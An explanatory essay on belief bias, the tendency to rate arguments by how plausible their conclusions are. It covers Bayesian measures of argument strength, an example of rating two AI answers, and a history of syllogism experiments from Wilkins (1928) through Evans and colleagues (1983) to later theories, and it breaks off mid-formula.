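# Belief bias: judging an argument by how plausible its conclusion is

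## How strong an argument is and how likely its conclusion is

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument as stronger when its conclusion is believable. Psychologists have studied it mostly with short logical puzzles, but it can arise wherever someone has to judge reasoning, such as when marking a student's essay or scoring an AI system's answers. Suppose a man tells a friend that exercise is good for the heart, and his reason is that his neighbour runs every morning and is always cheerful. The claim is true, but the reason barely supports it, since the neighbour could be just as cheerful if running did nothing for the heart. A friend who agrees with the conclusion may not notice how weak the reason is.

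It is just as ordinary to have a strong argument for an unlikely claim. A commuter's train has run every weekday for years, so it is unlikely to fail to come on any given morning. But if the departure board doesn't list the train and the platform is empty, the commuter has a strong argument that it isn't coming.

### Validity

Logicians call a deductive argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, regardless of how plausible the conclusion is. "All mammals live on land; whales are mammals; so whales live on land" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. "All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals" has true premises and a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that parrots, which also breathe air, are mammals. The first controlled experiment on belief bias, in 1983, used three-line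 arguments of this kind, called syllogisms.

Outside the laboratory, validity is a poor measure of how good an argument is. Most everyday arguments are invalid, yet some of them are excellent. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) give "God exists, because God exists" as an example of a valid argument that ought to persuade nobody. It is valid because the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. They explain its weakness by saying that we want to know both how convinced an argument leaves us and how much it changed our minds. A premise that restates the conclusion does not change the listener's mind, however convinced they were to begin with.

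Arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook fallacy. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed" also argues from a lack of evidence, but it can be a good argument if the trials would have detected toxicity. Telling the two apart requires a measure of strength that comes in degrees and depends on what the premises are about.

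### Bayes' rule in odds form

Zenker (2012), in *Bayesian Argumentation*, applies probability theory to ordinary arguments by treating the premises as evidence, E, and the conclusion as a hypothesis, H. Three quantities then matter. The prior is the probability a person gives the conclusion before seeing the argument. The posterior is the probability the person should give it after seeing the argument. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false, or P(E|H) divided by P(E|not-H).

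The rule that connects them takes two lines to derive. Bayes' theorem puts the posterior at P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E). Write the same formula for not-H, divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels, which is convenient because nobody then has to work out how probable the evidence was overall. What remains is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3, and a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the conclusion, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

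The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) considers J. Doe, a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive that day died within the year, so the prior probability that Doe was one of them is a little under 0.009. Suppose we then learn that Doe was 75 or older. About 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Doe's age is therefore a fairly strong argument that Doe died, but the posterior probability is still only about 0.08. Someone who hears the argument should think death roughly nine times as probable as before, but still think that Doe very probably survived.

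### Two AI answers

A rater, meaning a person who scores or approves AI answers for evaluation or training, might compare two answers to a user whose old laptop keeps shutting down and who has pasted in a crash log. Answer A is that the battery has worn out, and its reason is that the battery no longer holds the charge it once did. This restates the conclusion, and the same sentence could have appeared whether or not this battery was worn. Answer B is that one of the memory chips is faulty, and its reason is a run of errors in the log of a kind that is, say, 20 times as common on laptops with bad memory as on laptops without.

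Before reading either argument, the rater thinks a worn battery is 90% likely and faulty memory is 20% likely. A laptop can have both faults, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Prior odds | 9 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 20 |
| Posterior odds | 9 | 5 |
| Posterior | 0.90 | about 0.83 |

A rater who approves the answer with the likelier conclusion will choose A, even though A's argument did not make its conclusion any more likely and B's argument raised the probability of its conclusion from one in five to five in six. A's conclusion is still likelier because its prior probability was much higher. For B's conclusion to be as likely as A's, the log errors would have to be 36 times as common on laptops with bad memory as on other laptops.

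Choosing A is correct if the question is "Is the answer right?", because the user wants a working laptop and the battery is the more likely answer. B is much better if the question is "Does the argument support the answer?" A single score is ambiguous when nobody has said which question it answers. A posterior of 0.90 can come from a prior of 0.90 and an argument that provides no evidence, from a prior of 0.50 and a likelihood ratio of 9, or from a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood ratio of 81. Someone who sees only the 0.90 can't tell whether the argument was worthless or very strong, and a thumbs-up gives them even less information.

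These scores matter because developers train on them. In a common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the AI system so that its answers score higher on the second model. Developers also replace some of the human raters with AI judges, which are language models that score or approve an AI system's output. If approval mostly follows the plausibility of conclusions, this procedure will favour answers like A and do little to improve the reasons given for them. There is disagreement over whether raters should let the prior count towards a rating of quality, and Bayesian psychologists have pursued the question since 2004.

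### Why the likelihood ratio

Argument strength is how far an argument should move someone towards its conclusion. The posterior minus the prior is a problematic measure of this, because it varies with the listener's prior even when the argument stays the same. For example, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 20 moves a person who starts at 0.20 up to 0.83, a gain of 63 percentage points. A person who starts at 0.90 ends at 0.99 and gains 9 points, and one who starts at 0.01 ends at 0.17 and gains 16.

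Dividing the posterior by the prior has a similar problem. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, an online textbook page, gives the example of evidence that logically guarantees a conclusion, which is as strong as evidence can get. If someone was already 95% sure of the conclusion, this evidence raises their confidence to 100%, so the posterior is only about 1.05 times the prior. But the likelihood ratio is infinite (strictly, undefined), because the evidence could not have occurred if the conclusion were false.

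Philosophers disagree about whether the likelihood ratio is the right measure of support. Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, argues for its logarithm because, he says, no other measure in the historical literature meets a short list of reasonable requirements, including that support be greatest when the evidence entails the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation lists defenders of subtracting the prior from the posterior, and of a newer measure that divides this gain by the largest gain possible (0.63 out of 0.80 for answer B). Some philosophers think the different measures capture different and equally legitimate notions of support. Terms vary too. Zenker uses "force" for the change an argument brings about and "strength" for the posterior. The choice of measure makes little difference for answers A and B, since every measure of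 change shows no support from A's argument and a good deal from B's. The measures can give different results on finer comparisons, such as whether a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis more than another.

### Carnap's two senses of confirmation

Philosophers of science found the same ambiguity in the word "confirm". Salmon points out in *Confirmation and Relevance* that saying experiments have confirmed the special theory of relativity may mean that the theory is now very nearly certain, or only that particular observations made it more credible than it was before. A hypothesis can remain improbable even after a series of experiments has supported it, and a well-established hypothesis can still be probable when new evidence doesn't support it.

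The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who developed a formal logic of inductive support, named the two senses in 1962, in the preface to the second edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Firmness is how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence, and increase in firmness is how much the evidence raised that probability. In the laptop example, firmness is the posterior and increase in firmness is what the argument added. Carnap had criticised Carl Hempel in the first edition, published in 1950, for confusing the two senses, but in the new preface he conceded that he had confused them there too. He had classed evidence as confirming a hypothesis when it increased firmness, but his numerical "degree of confirmation" measured firmness itself.

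Karl Popper had noticed this confusion between support and probability, and he illustrated it with a die. Before the throw, the probability of a six is 1/6 and that of another number is 5/6. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six to 1/3 and lowers that of another number to 2/3. The information therefore supports "six" and counts against "not six", but "not six" is still twice as probable. The odds form gives the same result. An even number is certain if the throw is a six and has a probability of 2/5 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5, which raises the odds of a six from 1/5 to 1/2.

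Popper thought he had found a contradiction in Carnap's theory. Salmon replies that there is no contradiction and that the word "confirmation" has two meanings. He seems right, because every figure in the example follows from the ordinary rules of probability. But even specialists in confirmation slipped between the two meanings, and a rater with a few minutes for each answer and a box marked "quality" has far less help in keeping them apart.

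### Good's weight of evidence

The idea of measuring evidence by a likelihood ratio is much older than this dispute. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces it to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, and credits C. S. Peirce with the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, made the fullest case for measuring evidence this way.

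Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, starts from a courtroom. The only things that can bear on the weight of a piece of evidence, he argues, are how probable it would be if the accused were guilty and how probable it would be if the accused were innocent. How likely guilt seemed beforehand should not come into it. He adds a second requirement, that the final probability of guilt should depend only on the initial probability and the weight of the evidence. From these two it follows mathematically that weight must rise and fall with the ratio of the two probabilities. Good then takes the logarithm, so that weights add up as they do in the pan of a balance:

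initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds

Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, a unit named by analogy with the decibel. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, and Good thought this was about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. Answer B starts at −6 decibans, gains 13 from its argument, and finishes at +7. Answer A starts at about 9.5 and gains nothing from its argument, so it finishes ahead.

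Good expected jurors, doctors and most educated people to end up talking about evidence in this way. They haven't, but there is some evidence that the underlying judgement comes fairly naturally. In *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) had people judge, from the same materials, how probable a hypothesis was given the evidence and how much the evidence affected its credibility. The judgements of impact were more accurate and more consistent over time than the judgements of probability. AI answers are a considerable step from experimental materials, but if the finding carries over, raters could probably judge an argument usefully if asked to do so separately.

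Separate verdicts should also make it easier to see what raters disagree about. Hahn and Oaksford point out that two people with different priors can agree on the relative strength of arguments if they agree about the reasons. Suppose a second rater, who repairs laptops, gives faulty memory a prior of 0.60 and agrees with the first rater about everything else. This rater's posterior for answer B is about 0.97, and B rates higher than A on both questions. The two raters would give opposite approvals even though they agree about both arguments.

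Raters need not agree on the likelihood ratio, though, because hypotheses seldom fix an exact probability for the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Raters have to estimate how often those log errors turn up on laptops with sound memory, and a rater who has seen plenty of them on healthy machines will put the ratio well below 20. A rater's existing beliefs can therefore affect the verdict through both the prior and the estimate of the ratio, but only the kind of beliefs that go into the ratio bear on how good the argument is.

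## From attitude studies to a controlled experiment, 1928 to 1983

Psychologists who wanted to know whether people judge an argument by its conclusion started with syllogisms, because form alone determines whether a syllogism is valid. Experimenters can therefore mark the answers without estimating probabilities. They can also keep the form, change the words, and see whether people change their verdicts.

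### The early studies

In 1928, Wilkins gave college students a four-part reasoning test, which Wallace (1970) describes in detail in *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence*. Each part was meant to repeat the same logical forms in different words. One part used familiar words and conclusions that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as that all of Mary's cats were black. Another used letters, and a third used unfamiliar words such as "tiksatopses". The last part used what Wilkins called "suggestive" material, in which valid arguments mostly had plainly false conclusions and invalid arguments mostly had plainly true ones. Students did best on the familiar part.

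One suggestive item asked students whether it follows that all British people are English if all Anglo-Saxons are English and all British people are Anglo-Saxons. It does follow, although the conclusion is false because Scots are British but not English. In *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*, Parrott (1967) criticizes Wilkins for personally deciding which material was suggestive, for not exactly matching the logical forms in the different parts, and for including little statistical analysis.

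In *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*, Janis and Frick (1943) asked 19 participants to judge whether syllogisms were valid and then mark whether they agreed with each conclusion. Participants made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and more on valid arguments when they disagreed, which is the pattern belief bias would produce.

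Morgan and Morton's 1944 study is better known but much weaker. They compared syllogisms written in letters with syllogisms on emotionally charged subjects, found that people chose different conclusions in the two sets, and attributed the differences to personal convictions. But they never asked participants what their convictions were. The charged syllogisms were also longer, and Wallace points out that they contained words like "most" and "usually" and offered conclusions of the form "X's may be Y's". Some answers may have changed because this wording led people to judge how probable a conclusion was instead of whether it followed.

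Lefford's study of 1946 had a subtler flaw. Participants scored far lower on emotional syllogisms than on neutral ones, and Lefford attributed the difference to emotion. Wallace suspected that the two sets also differed in how often judging an argument by the truth of its conclusion would give the right answer, and asked two American women to guess how students in 1941 would have seen each conclusion. They agreed on twelve of the neutral conclusions, and in eleven of these a person who went by the conclusion would have judged the argument correctly. Of twelve emotional conclusions on which both gave a view, nine would have led that person to the wrong answer. Two people's guesses about opinions of almost thirty years earlier are weak evidence, but they show that belief bias could explain Lefford's result.

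By the 1980s the early work had a poor reputation. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, complain that some of the studies found only weak effects and did not test them for statistical significance, while others used badly worded problems or had people rate believability and validity in the same session. When people rate both together, one rating can influence the other, so a person who has just called a conclusion false may be reluctant to call the argument for it valid. Janis and Frick protected the validity judgements by asking about agreement last, but the agreement ratings were still exposed, since someone who has just accepted an argument may be more inclined to agree with its conclusion.

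### The rationalist reply

Some psychologists doubted that belief was overriding logic. Mary Henle, the best known of them, argued in 1962 that people who seem to reason badly have often reasoned well about a different problem. They may change a premise's meaning when they restate it, leave a premise out, or add one of their own. They may also fail to "accept the logical task", meaning that they judge whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

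Henle and Michael had earlier tried to show that clearer instructions remove much of the difficulty. In one experiment, participants got 56% of emotionally charged syllogisms right. In the next, the experimenter taught a new group to solve syllogisms with diagrams and took questions until everyone understood the task, and the score rose to 82%. Wallace is not convinced that the training only clarified the task, because it also taught participants a method for checking validity. The second group was also much smaller and quite different, with 15 graduates from a public speaking class.

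The most precise version of the rationalist reply concerns conversion, which means swapping the two terms of a statement. Many people read "All A are B" as also meaning that all B are A. Wilkins had noticed this in 1928. Students could see that "All horses are animals" does not make all animals horses, but some felt sure that the same statement could be reversed when it was written with x's and y's. In Wilkins's test, 26% accepted that if all good students get high grades in intelligence tests, then everyone with high grades in those tests is a good student.

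Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980), in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, explained results that others had put down to prejudice as the result of conversion, or reading "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A". One of their examples has the premises "All Russians are Bolsheviks" and "Some Bolsheviks are undemocratic people", and the tempting conclusion that some undemocratic people are Russian. This doesn't follow, because the undemocratic Bolsheviks might all be from other countries. But if a reader takes the first premise to mean that all Bolsheviks are Russians too, the conclusion does follow. On this account, the reader reasons correctly from a misread premise. Beliefs still matter indirectly, because they affect whether people reverse the premise. Knowing that some animals aren't horses stops people from reversing "All horses are animals", while a stereotype may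 encourage them to reverse a statement.

To test this, Revlin and colleagues gave 26 students syllogisms with controversial premises and neutral conclusions. A typical premise was that all the black people in an invented town were welfare recipients. In a questionnaire, the students also estimated what percentage of black people receive welfare and what percentage of welfare recipients are black. The researchers counted students who put the second figure at 60% or more as believing the reversed premise. Using these estimates, the conversion model predicted 80% of answers, while guessing among the five options would have matched 20%. On problems where reversing a premise changes the answer, students who believed the reversed premise made the predicted error 82% of the time, compared with 49% for the others. This is good evidence that some apparent failures of logic begin with how people read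 the premises.

A second experiment tested belief bias directly, using problems where conversion could not change the answer. The 25 students got 83% of the valid problems right when the correct conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 67% when it conflicted. Revlin and colleagues considered this a modest effect. They noted that when students got a valid problem of the conflicting kind wrong, they chose the believable conclusion less than half the time.

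The problems may have kept the effect small. One gave the premises that no US governors belong to the Harem Club and that some Arabian sheiks do. The researchers treated "No Arabian sheiks are U.S. governors" as the believable answer and "Some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors" as the logical one. Evans and colleagues point out that both statements are true, so a student could pick the logical answer without going against any belief. They add that most of Revlin's syllogisms were valid, although there was already some evidence that belief has more effect on invalid ones. The correct answers also resembled their premises in wording. People given one premise with "no" and another with "some" tend to favour a conclusion of the form "some are not", whether or not it follows, and this habit would have led Revlin's students to correct answers without logical reasoning.

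### A test that conversion cannot explain

Evans and colleagues, at Plymouth Polytechnic in England, built their experiment around premises that keep their meaning when their terms are swapped, or "converted". "No A are B" means the same as "no B are A", and "some C are B" means the same as "some B are C". Converting these premises therefore cannot change whether an argument is valid. If conversion fully explained belief bias, people given these premises should show none.

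"No A are B" and "Some C are B" together imply that some C are not A, because the C's that are B cannot be A's. They do not imply that some A are not C, since every A might be a C that is not B. The researchers chose words that make one order of the conclusion sound true and the other sound false, which gave them four kinds of problem. These are the versions about cigarettes.

| Problem | Premises | Conclusion |
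|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes |
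| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive |

The invalid but believable problem is the most likely to mislead a reader. Its conclusion is obviously true, since heroin is addictive and is not a cigarette, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If some cigarettes were cheap and the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true, but the conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

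All four conclusions had the form "some are not", so a preference for conclusions that sound like the premises could not favour one problem over another. Participants also judged only one conclusion per problem, which avoided the trouble with the governors and sheiks.

A separate group of 32 people had rated the conclusions for believability on a scale from 1 to 7, so nobody judged both believability and validity in the same session. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" averaged 6.25, and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" averaged 2.81.

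In Experiment 1, 24 students each solved one problem of every kind. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles about police dogs, aid to poor countries, smoking or wealth. Each student saw a different topic for each kind of problem. The students were instructed to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer yes if the conclusion "necessarily follows from the statements in the passage". After giving each answer, they explained their reasoning aloud.

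### The results

The table gives the percentage of conclusions students accepted in all three experiments. The last two rows are averages, in percentage points. The effect of belief is how much more often students accepted believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, and the effect of validity is how much more often they accepted the conclusions of valid arguments than those of invalid ones.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
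|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 24 | 64 | 32 |
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Effect of belief | 65 | 38 | 49 |
| Effect of validity | 19 | 35 | 35 |

In Experiment 1, students accepted 92% of believable conclusions and 27% of unbelievable ones, a difference of 65 points. They accepted 69% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, a difference of 19 points. Belief therefore had more than three times the effect of validity, even though the instructions asked only about validity. When logic and belief conflicted, the students were right 27% of the time, far below the 67% that Revlin and colleagues had reported.

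Belief affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than valid ones. When the conclusion was believable rather than unbelievable, acceptance rose from 46% to 92% for valid arguments and from 8% to 92% for invalid ones. Validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable, but it raised acceptance by 38 points when the conclusion was unbelievable. Psychologists have been trying to explain this belief-by-validity interaction ever since, and they disagree about whether it shows that people reason better about conclusions they doubt.

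In Experiment 2, Evans and colleagues tested two other explanations. Placing the premises in an article might have distracted people from the logic, and having to explain their answers might have changed those answers. One group of 16 students saw only the premises, another read the passages without having to speak, a third thought aloud while working, and a fourth repeated the original procedure. Every group showed the same pattern, with no significant differences between them, but groups of 16 are too small to rule out moderate differences. Students who saw only the premises accepted 44% of the invalid but believable conclusions, while the other groups accepted between 63% and 75%, so the passages may have made people's reasoning somewhat worse.

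Experiment 2 also tested whether the order of terms in the conclusion mattered. In Experiment 1, all the valid conclusions had run from C to A and all the invalid ones from A to C, and other research had suggested that people prefer the C-to-A order with these premises. Experiment 2 used both orders for valid and invalid conclusions, and the order made no significant difference.

Students might also have judged valid arguments correctly by matching words instead of reasoning, because in the valid arguments so far, "some" had applied to the same term in the premise and the conclusion. Experiment 3 therefore added problems of the form "No B are A; some B are C; so some C are not A", where matching doesn't help. Students did about equally well on both forms, which suggests that they really were sensitive to validity.

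The instructions in Experiment 3 were also stricter. They told students to use only the information given and to say yes "if, and only if" the conclusion logically followed, and they repeated the point at the end. Belief still shifted acceptance by about 49 points. This makes it hard to argue that the students had simply misunderstood the task. They may instead have understood the instructions but been unable to follow them.

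Belief affected invalid arguments more than valid ones in all three experiments, but the gap shrank from 38 points in Experiment 1 to 29 in Experiment 2 and 23 in Experiment 3, where it just missed statistical significance. In the two later experiments, validity also made some difference to believable conclusions, about 20 points in one and 24 in the other. Experiment 1, the smallest of the three, was therefore the only one in which students ignored logic completely when the conclusion was believable.

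### What the students said

The students' spoken explanations give some idea of how they reached their answers. They had accepted the conclusion of a valid but unbelievable problem 79% of the time when their explanation mentioned both premises, and 31% of the time when it did not. They were also much more likely to reject the conclusion when they brought in irrelevant information from elsewhere in the passage or from their own knowledge.

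Explanations given after an answer may only justify it, so Evans and colleagues looked separately at the 48 students who had thought aloud while they worked. They sorted the explanations by which parts of the argument the student mentioned and in what order. In about 40% of cases the student discussed the conclusion without mentioning a premise. In nearly 30% the student went from the conclusion to the premises, and in about a quarter from the premises to the conclusion. The next table shows how often each approach led to the answer that agreed with belief, on problems where that answer was wrong.

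| | Conclusion only | Conclusion, then premises | Premises, then conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, unbelievable | 70% | 48% | 30% |
| Invalid, believable | 73% | 78% | 54% |

The students who began from the premises were the least swayed by belief, but they still gave the wrong answer more than half the time on invalid problems with believable conclusions. The students who talked only about the conclusion must have picked up something from the premises they never mentioned, because they rejected unbelievable conclusions 98% of the time when the argument was invalid and 70% of the time when it was valid.

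The experiments don't establish that people should read the premises before the conclusion, because the students chose where to begin, and those who were reasoning carefully may have turned to the premises for that reason. A student's approach does not seem to have been a fixed trait either. In Experiment 3 each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, one in each logical form, and their answer to the first was almost no help in predicting their answer to the second. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second.

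The rationalist account remains plausible for some errors. Conversion cannot explain these results, but it may well explain errors on premises that begin with "all", which Evans and colleagues avoided. Barston also reports in her doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning* (1986), that some spoken explanations suggested that people had misread the premises in other ways. Six students in Experiment 2 behaved much as Henle would have expected. They accepted an invalid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, and all six mentioned both premises and nothing irrelevant. They seem to have put their beliefs aside and then made a mistake in the logic.

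### Small samples and shared beliefs

The experiments were small. Each student in Experiment 1 judged only one problem of each kind, so the 46% acceptance rate for valid but unbelievable conclusions was 11 of 24 people, and three more acceptances would have raised it to 58%. All participants in the three experiments were students at one polytechnic, and all the problems used one valid pattern of argument or a close equivalent. The direction of the effects is reliable because it was the same each time, but the estimates of their size are imprecise.

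Students might also have rejected an argument because of an odd premise, without reaching the conclusion, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. Evans and colleagues reply that most students attended to the conclusion first on these problems. The materials in Experiment 1 provide a better answer, because the valid but unbelievable problem and the invalid but believable one had the same premises. Students accepted 46% of the conclusions in the first case and 92% in the second, a difference that strange premises can't explain.

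The choice of conclusions is a more serious limit. The researchers picked statements that most people would rate on the same side of the scale, but never asked the students who did the reasoning what they themselves believed. Ratings varied more for the unbelievable statements, which averaged about 3 out of 7 on the original four topics, with standard deviations between 1.6 and 1.9 points. Some students may have thought it quite possible that some cigarettes are not addictive. The design works for comparing averages, but it can't show how strongly a person's verdict depends on their own prior belief. That matters when people start out divided about a conclusion, such as whether the laptop has a bad battery or faulty memory.

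Findings about how people judge somebody else's conclusion may also not apply when they draw their own. When Barston used similar material but had people work out a conclusion themselves, belief bias did not appear. She did not take this to mean that the task protects people from the bias, because other researchers had by then found an effect on it, apparently with beliefs that were more prominent in people's minds.

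## Weaker reasoning or a lower bar: explanations from 1983 to the present

Belief could affect a person's verdict on an argument in two ways. People may reason less well about a conclusion they already accept, which makes them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Or they may reason equally well about every argument but require less support before accepting a plausible conclusion. If belief only lowers the bar in this way, an analyst can still recover information about the arguments from the verdicts by comparing arguments whose conclusions are equally plausible. If belief weakens the reasoning, the verdicts lack some of that information.

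According to nearly every theory of belief bias before 2010, people's beliefs changed how they reasoned. The main evidence was the belief-by-validity interaction found in 1983, which seemed to show that people reason better about claims they doubt.

### Selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity

Evans and colleagues suggested two explanations for their results. One, selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first, accept it if they believe it, and examine the logic only if they don't. This fits the finding that many students discussed the conclusion without mentioning a premise. It also implies that validity should make no difference to whether people accept believable conclusions, but that was true only in the first of the three experiments. In the other two, some students must have been checking arguments they were already inclined to accept.

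Neutral conclusions, which people have no reason to believe or disbelieve, provide another test of selective scrutiny, the idea that people accept believable conclusions without checking the logic and reason about the rest. If this is right, people should accept believable conclusions more often than neutral ones, and treat unbelievable conclusions much like neutral ones. Evans, Handley and Harper (2001), in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, found that people did accept believable conclusions more often. But they also found a marked tendency to reject unbelievable ones, on every kind of syllogism they tried, even when they asked only whether the conclusion was possible. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, had already concluded that belief bias is mainly a tendency to reject unbelievable arguments. Selective scrutiny doesn't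 explain this tendency, because people who check the logic of an unbelievable conclusion should accept it when it follows.

Misinterpreted necessity is the idea that people don't fully grasp what "necessarily follows" means. The premises of an invalid argument may rule the conclusion out, as in "All flowers have petals; no pebbles have petals; so some pebbles are flowers". Or they may leave it open, as in "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; so all roses are flowers", an example from *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018). Psychologists call an argument determinate if its premises either prove the conclusion or rule it out, and indeterminate if they leave it open. Someone who doesn't realise that a merely possible conclusion should be rejected can't decide about the roses argument from its premises, and may fall back on what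 they know about roses.

If misinterpreted necessity fully explains belief bias, belief should affect only indeterminate arguments. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) reports two experiments that used only determinate syllogisms. The belief-by-validity interaction disappeared, as the theory predicts. Valid arguments are harder to explain this way. Their premises guarantee the conclusion, so belief should not affect verdicts on them, but in 1983 it affected those verdicts too.

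### Mental models

Oakhill and Johnson-Laird proposed in the 1980s that people reason by building mental models, which are imagined situations where the premises are true. Someone judging the argument about roses might first imagine an ordinary garden, where both premises and the conclusion are true. To discover that the argument is invalid, the person has to imagine something stranger, such as a world where roses are petal-shaped sweets rather than flowers. The premises can still be true there, but the conclusion is false.

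Belief affects how long people look for a counterexample. If the first model they build makes a believable conclusion true, they tend to stop there and accept the argument. If it makes an unbelievable conclusion true, they look for a counterexample, and when the argument is invalid they may find one. People should therefore detect invalid arguments more often when they doubt the conclusion.

This theory also explains why the interaction disappeared with determinate syllogisms. When the premises rule a conclusion out, it is false in every model, so people can reject it after building only one. Newstead and colleagues realised that their first two experiments could not distinguish the mental models explanation from misinterpreted necessity, so they ran three more that could, and the results favoured mental models. They concluded that people try to model the premises but fail to build alternative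 models when a believable conclusion fits their first model.

This theory also has trouble explaining why people often reject valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. Such arguments have no counterexamples, so a longer search should still end in acceptance. The theory needs a further assumption, perhaps that people who lose track during the search rely on their beliefs instead.

Oakhill and Johnson-Laird had studied people who drew their own conclusions, a task on which Barston found no belief bias. Morley, Evans and Handley ran four experiments for *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2004) and found belief bias when people evaluated a given conclusion but not when they had to produce one. The order of information in the premises affected the conclusions people produced but not their evaluations. This suggests that people work forwards from the premises when they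 have no conclusion to evaluate, and backwards from the conclusion when they are given one, as raters of AI answers always are.

### Instructions and time limits

If people misunderstand logical necessity, explaining it better should reduce belief bias. Newstead and colleagues had reported some success with such instructions. Evans, Newstead and Allen tested them again in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). Their first experiment stressed the principle of necessity, but belief bias persisted. Their second repeated the earlier procedure exactly, including the problems that had neutral conclusions, and belief still had a significant effect. In the third, elaborated instructions that didn't specifically mention logical necessity reduced the bias, but the researchers concluded from all three experiments that instruction could not eliminate it.

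These results count against misinterpreted necessity as the main explanation, since instructions that addressed the misunderstanding failed twice and instructions that didn't address it worked. Misinterpretation may still explain the bias in some people. According to *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, by Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, many earlier attempts to reduce the bias failed, and those that succeeded did not replicate. The paper reports that a subtle change in how participants are told what the task requires strongly improved accuracy, as Mary Henle might have expected.

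Dual-process theory attributes the same errors to a conflict between two kinds of thinking. Fast heuristic processes take little effort and produce a response based on believability. Slower analytic processes can work out the logic and sometimes override that response. Hurrying people should increase belief bias because it leaves them less time for analytic thinking.

In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared the usual procedure with one in which people had to answer each syllogism within 10 seconds. The time limit increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct answers, both substantially. The experiment is good evidence that checking the logic takes time, but weaker evidence for two separate kinds of process. If people had a single process that gathered support gradually, cutting it short would also leave them with less support for an answer, and they might then rely more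 on what they already believed.

Evans, Handley and Harper combined dual processes with mental models in an account they called selective processing. They proposed that people first judge whether the conclusion is believable, then look for a model that confirms it if they believe it or one that refutes it if they don't, so even the slower reasoning is one-sided. In *When logic and belief collide* (2011), Stupple, Ball and colleagues divided people into three groups by how often they gave the logical answer and compared their response times. The group with the fewest logical answers and the most belief bias answered quickly, as expected if they relied on heuristics.

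Other results fit less well. Some dual-process theories hold that belief provides the default answer and logic arrives later, with effort. If so, logic should have little effect on judgments of believability. *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* tested this in five experiments that asked people to judge conclusions either by whether they followed or by whether they were believable. Contrary to the prediction, whether a conclusion followed did affect judgments of its believability. The time-pressure result still stands, but we can no longer infer from it that belief is fast and logic is slow.

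### Knowing the answer or guessing it

All these theories tried to explain the interaction in acceptance rates. Klauer, Musch and Naumer argued in 2000 that acceptance rates cannot show which theory is right, because a "yes" may come from reasoning or from a guess. They built a model to separate the two, which Winiger, Singmann and Kellen describe in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets* (2018). With probability r, a person works out whether the argument is valid and answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses, and says yes with probability g. The believability of the conclusion can change r, g or both.

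Let H be the acceptance rate for valid arguments and F the rate for invalid ones. If r is the same for both, then:

H = r + (1 − r)g

F = (1 − r)g

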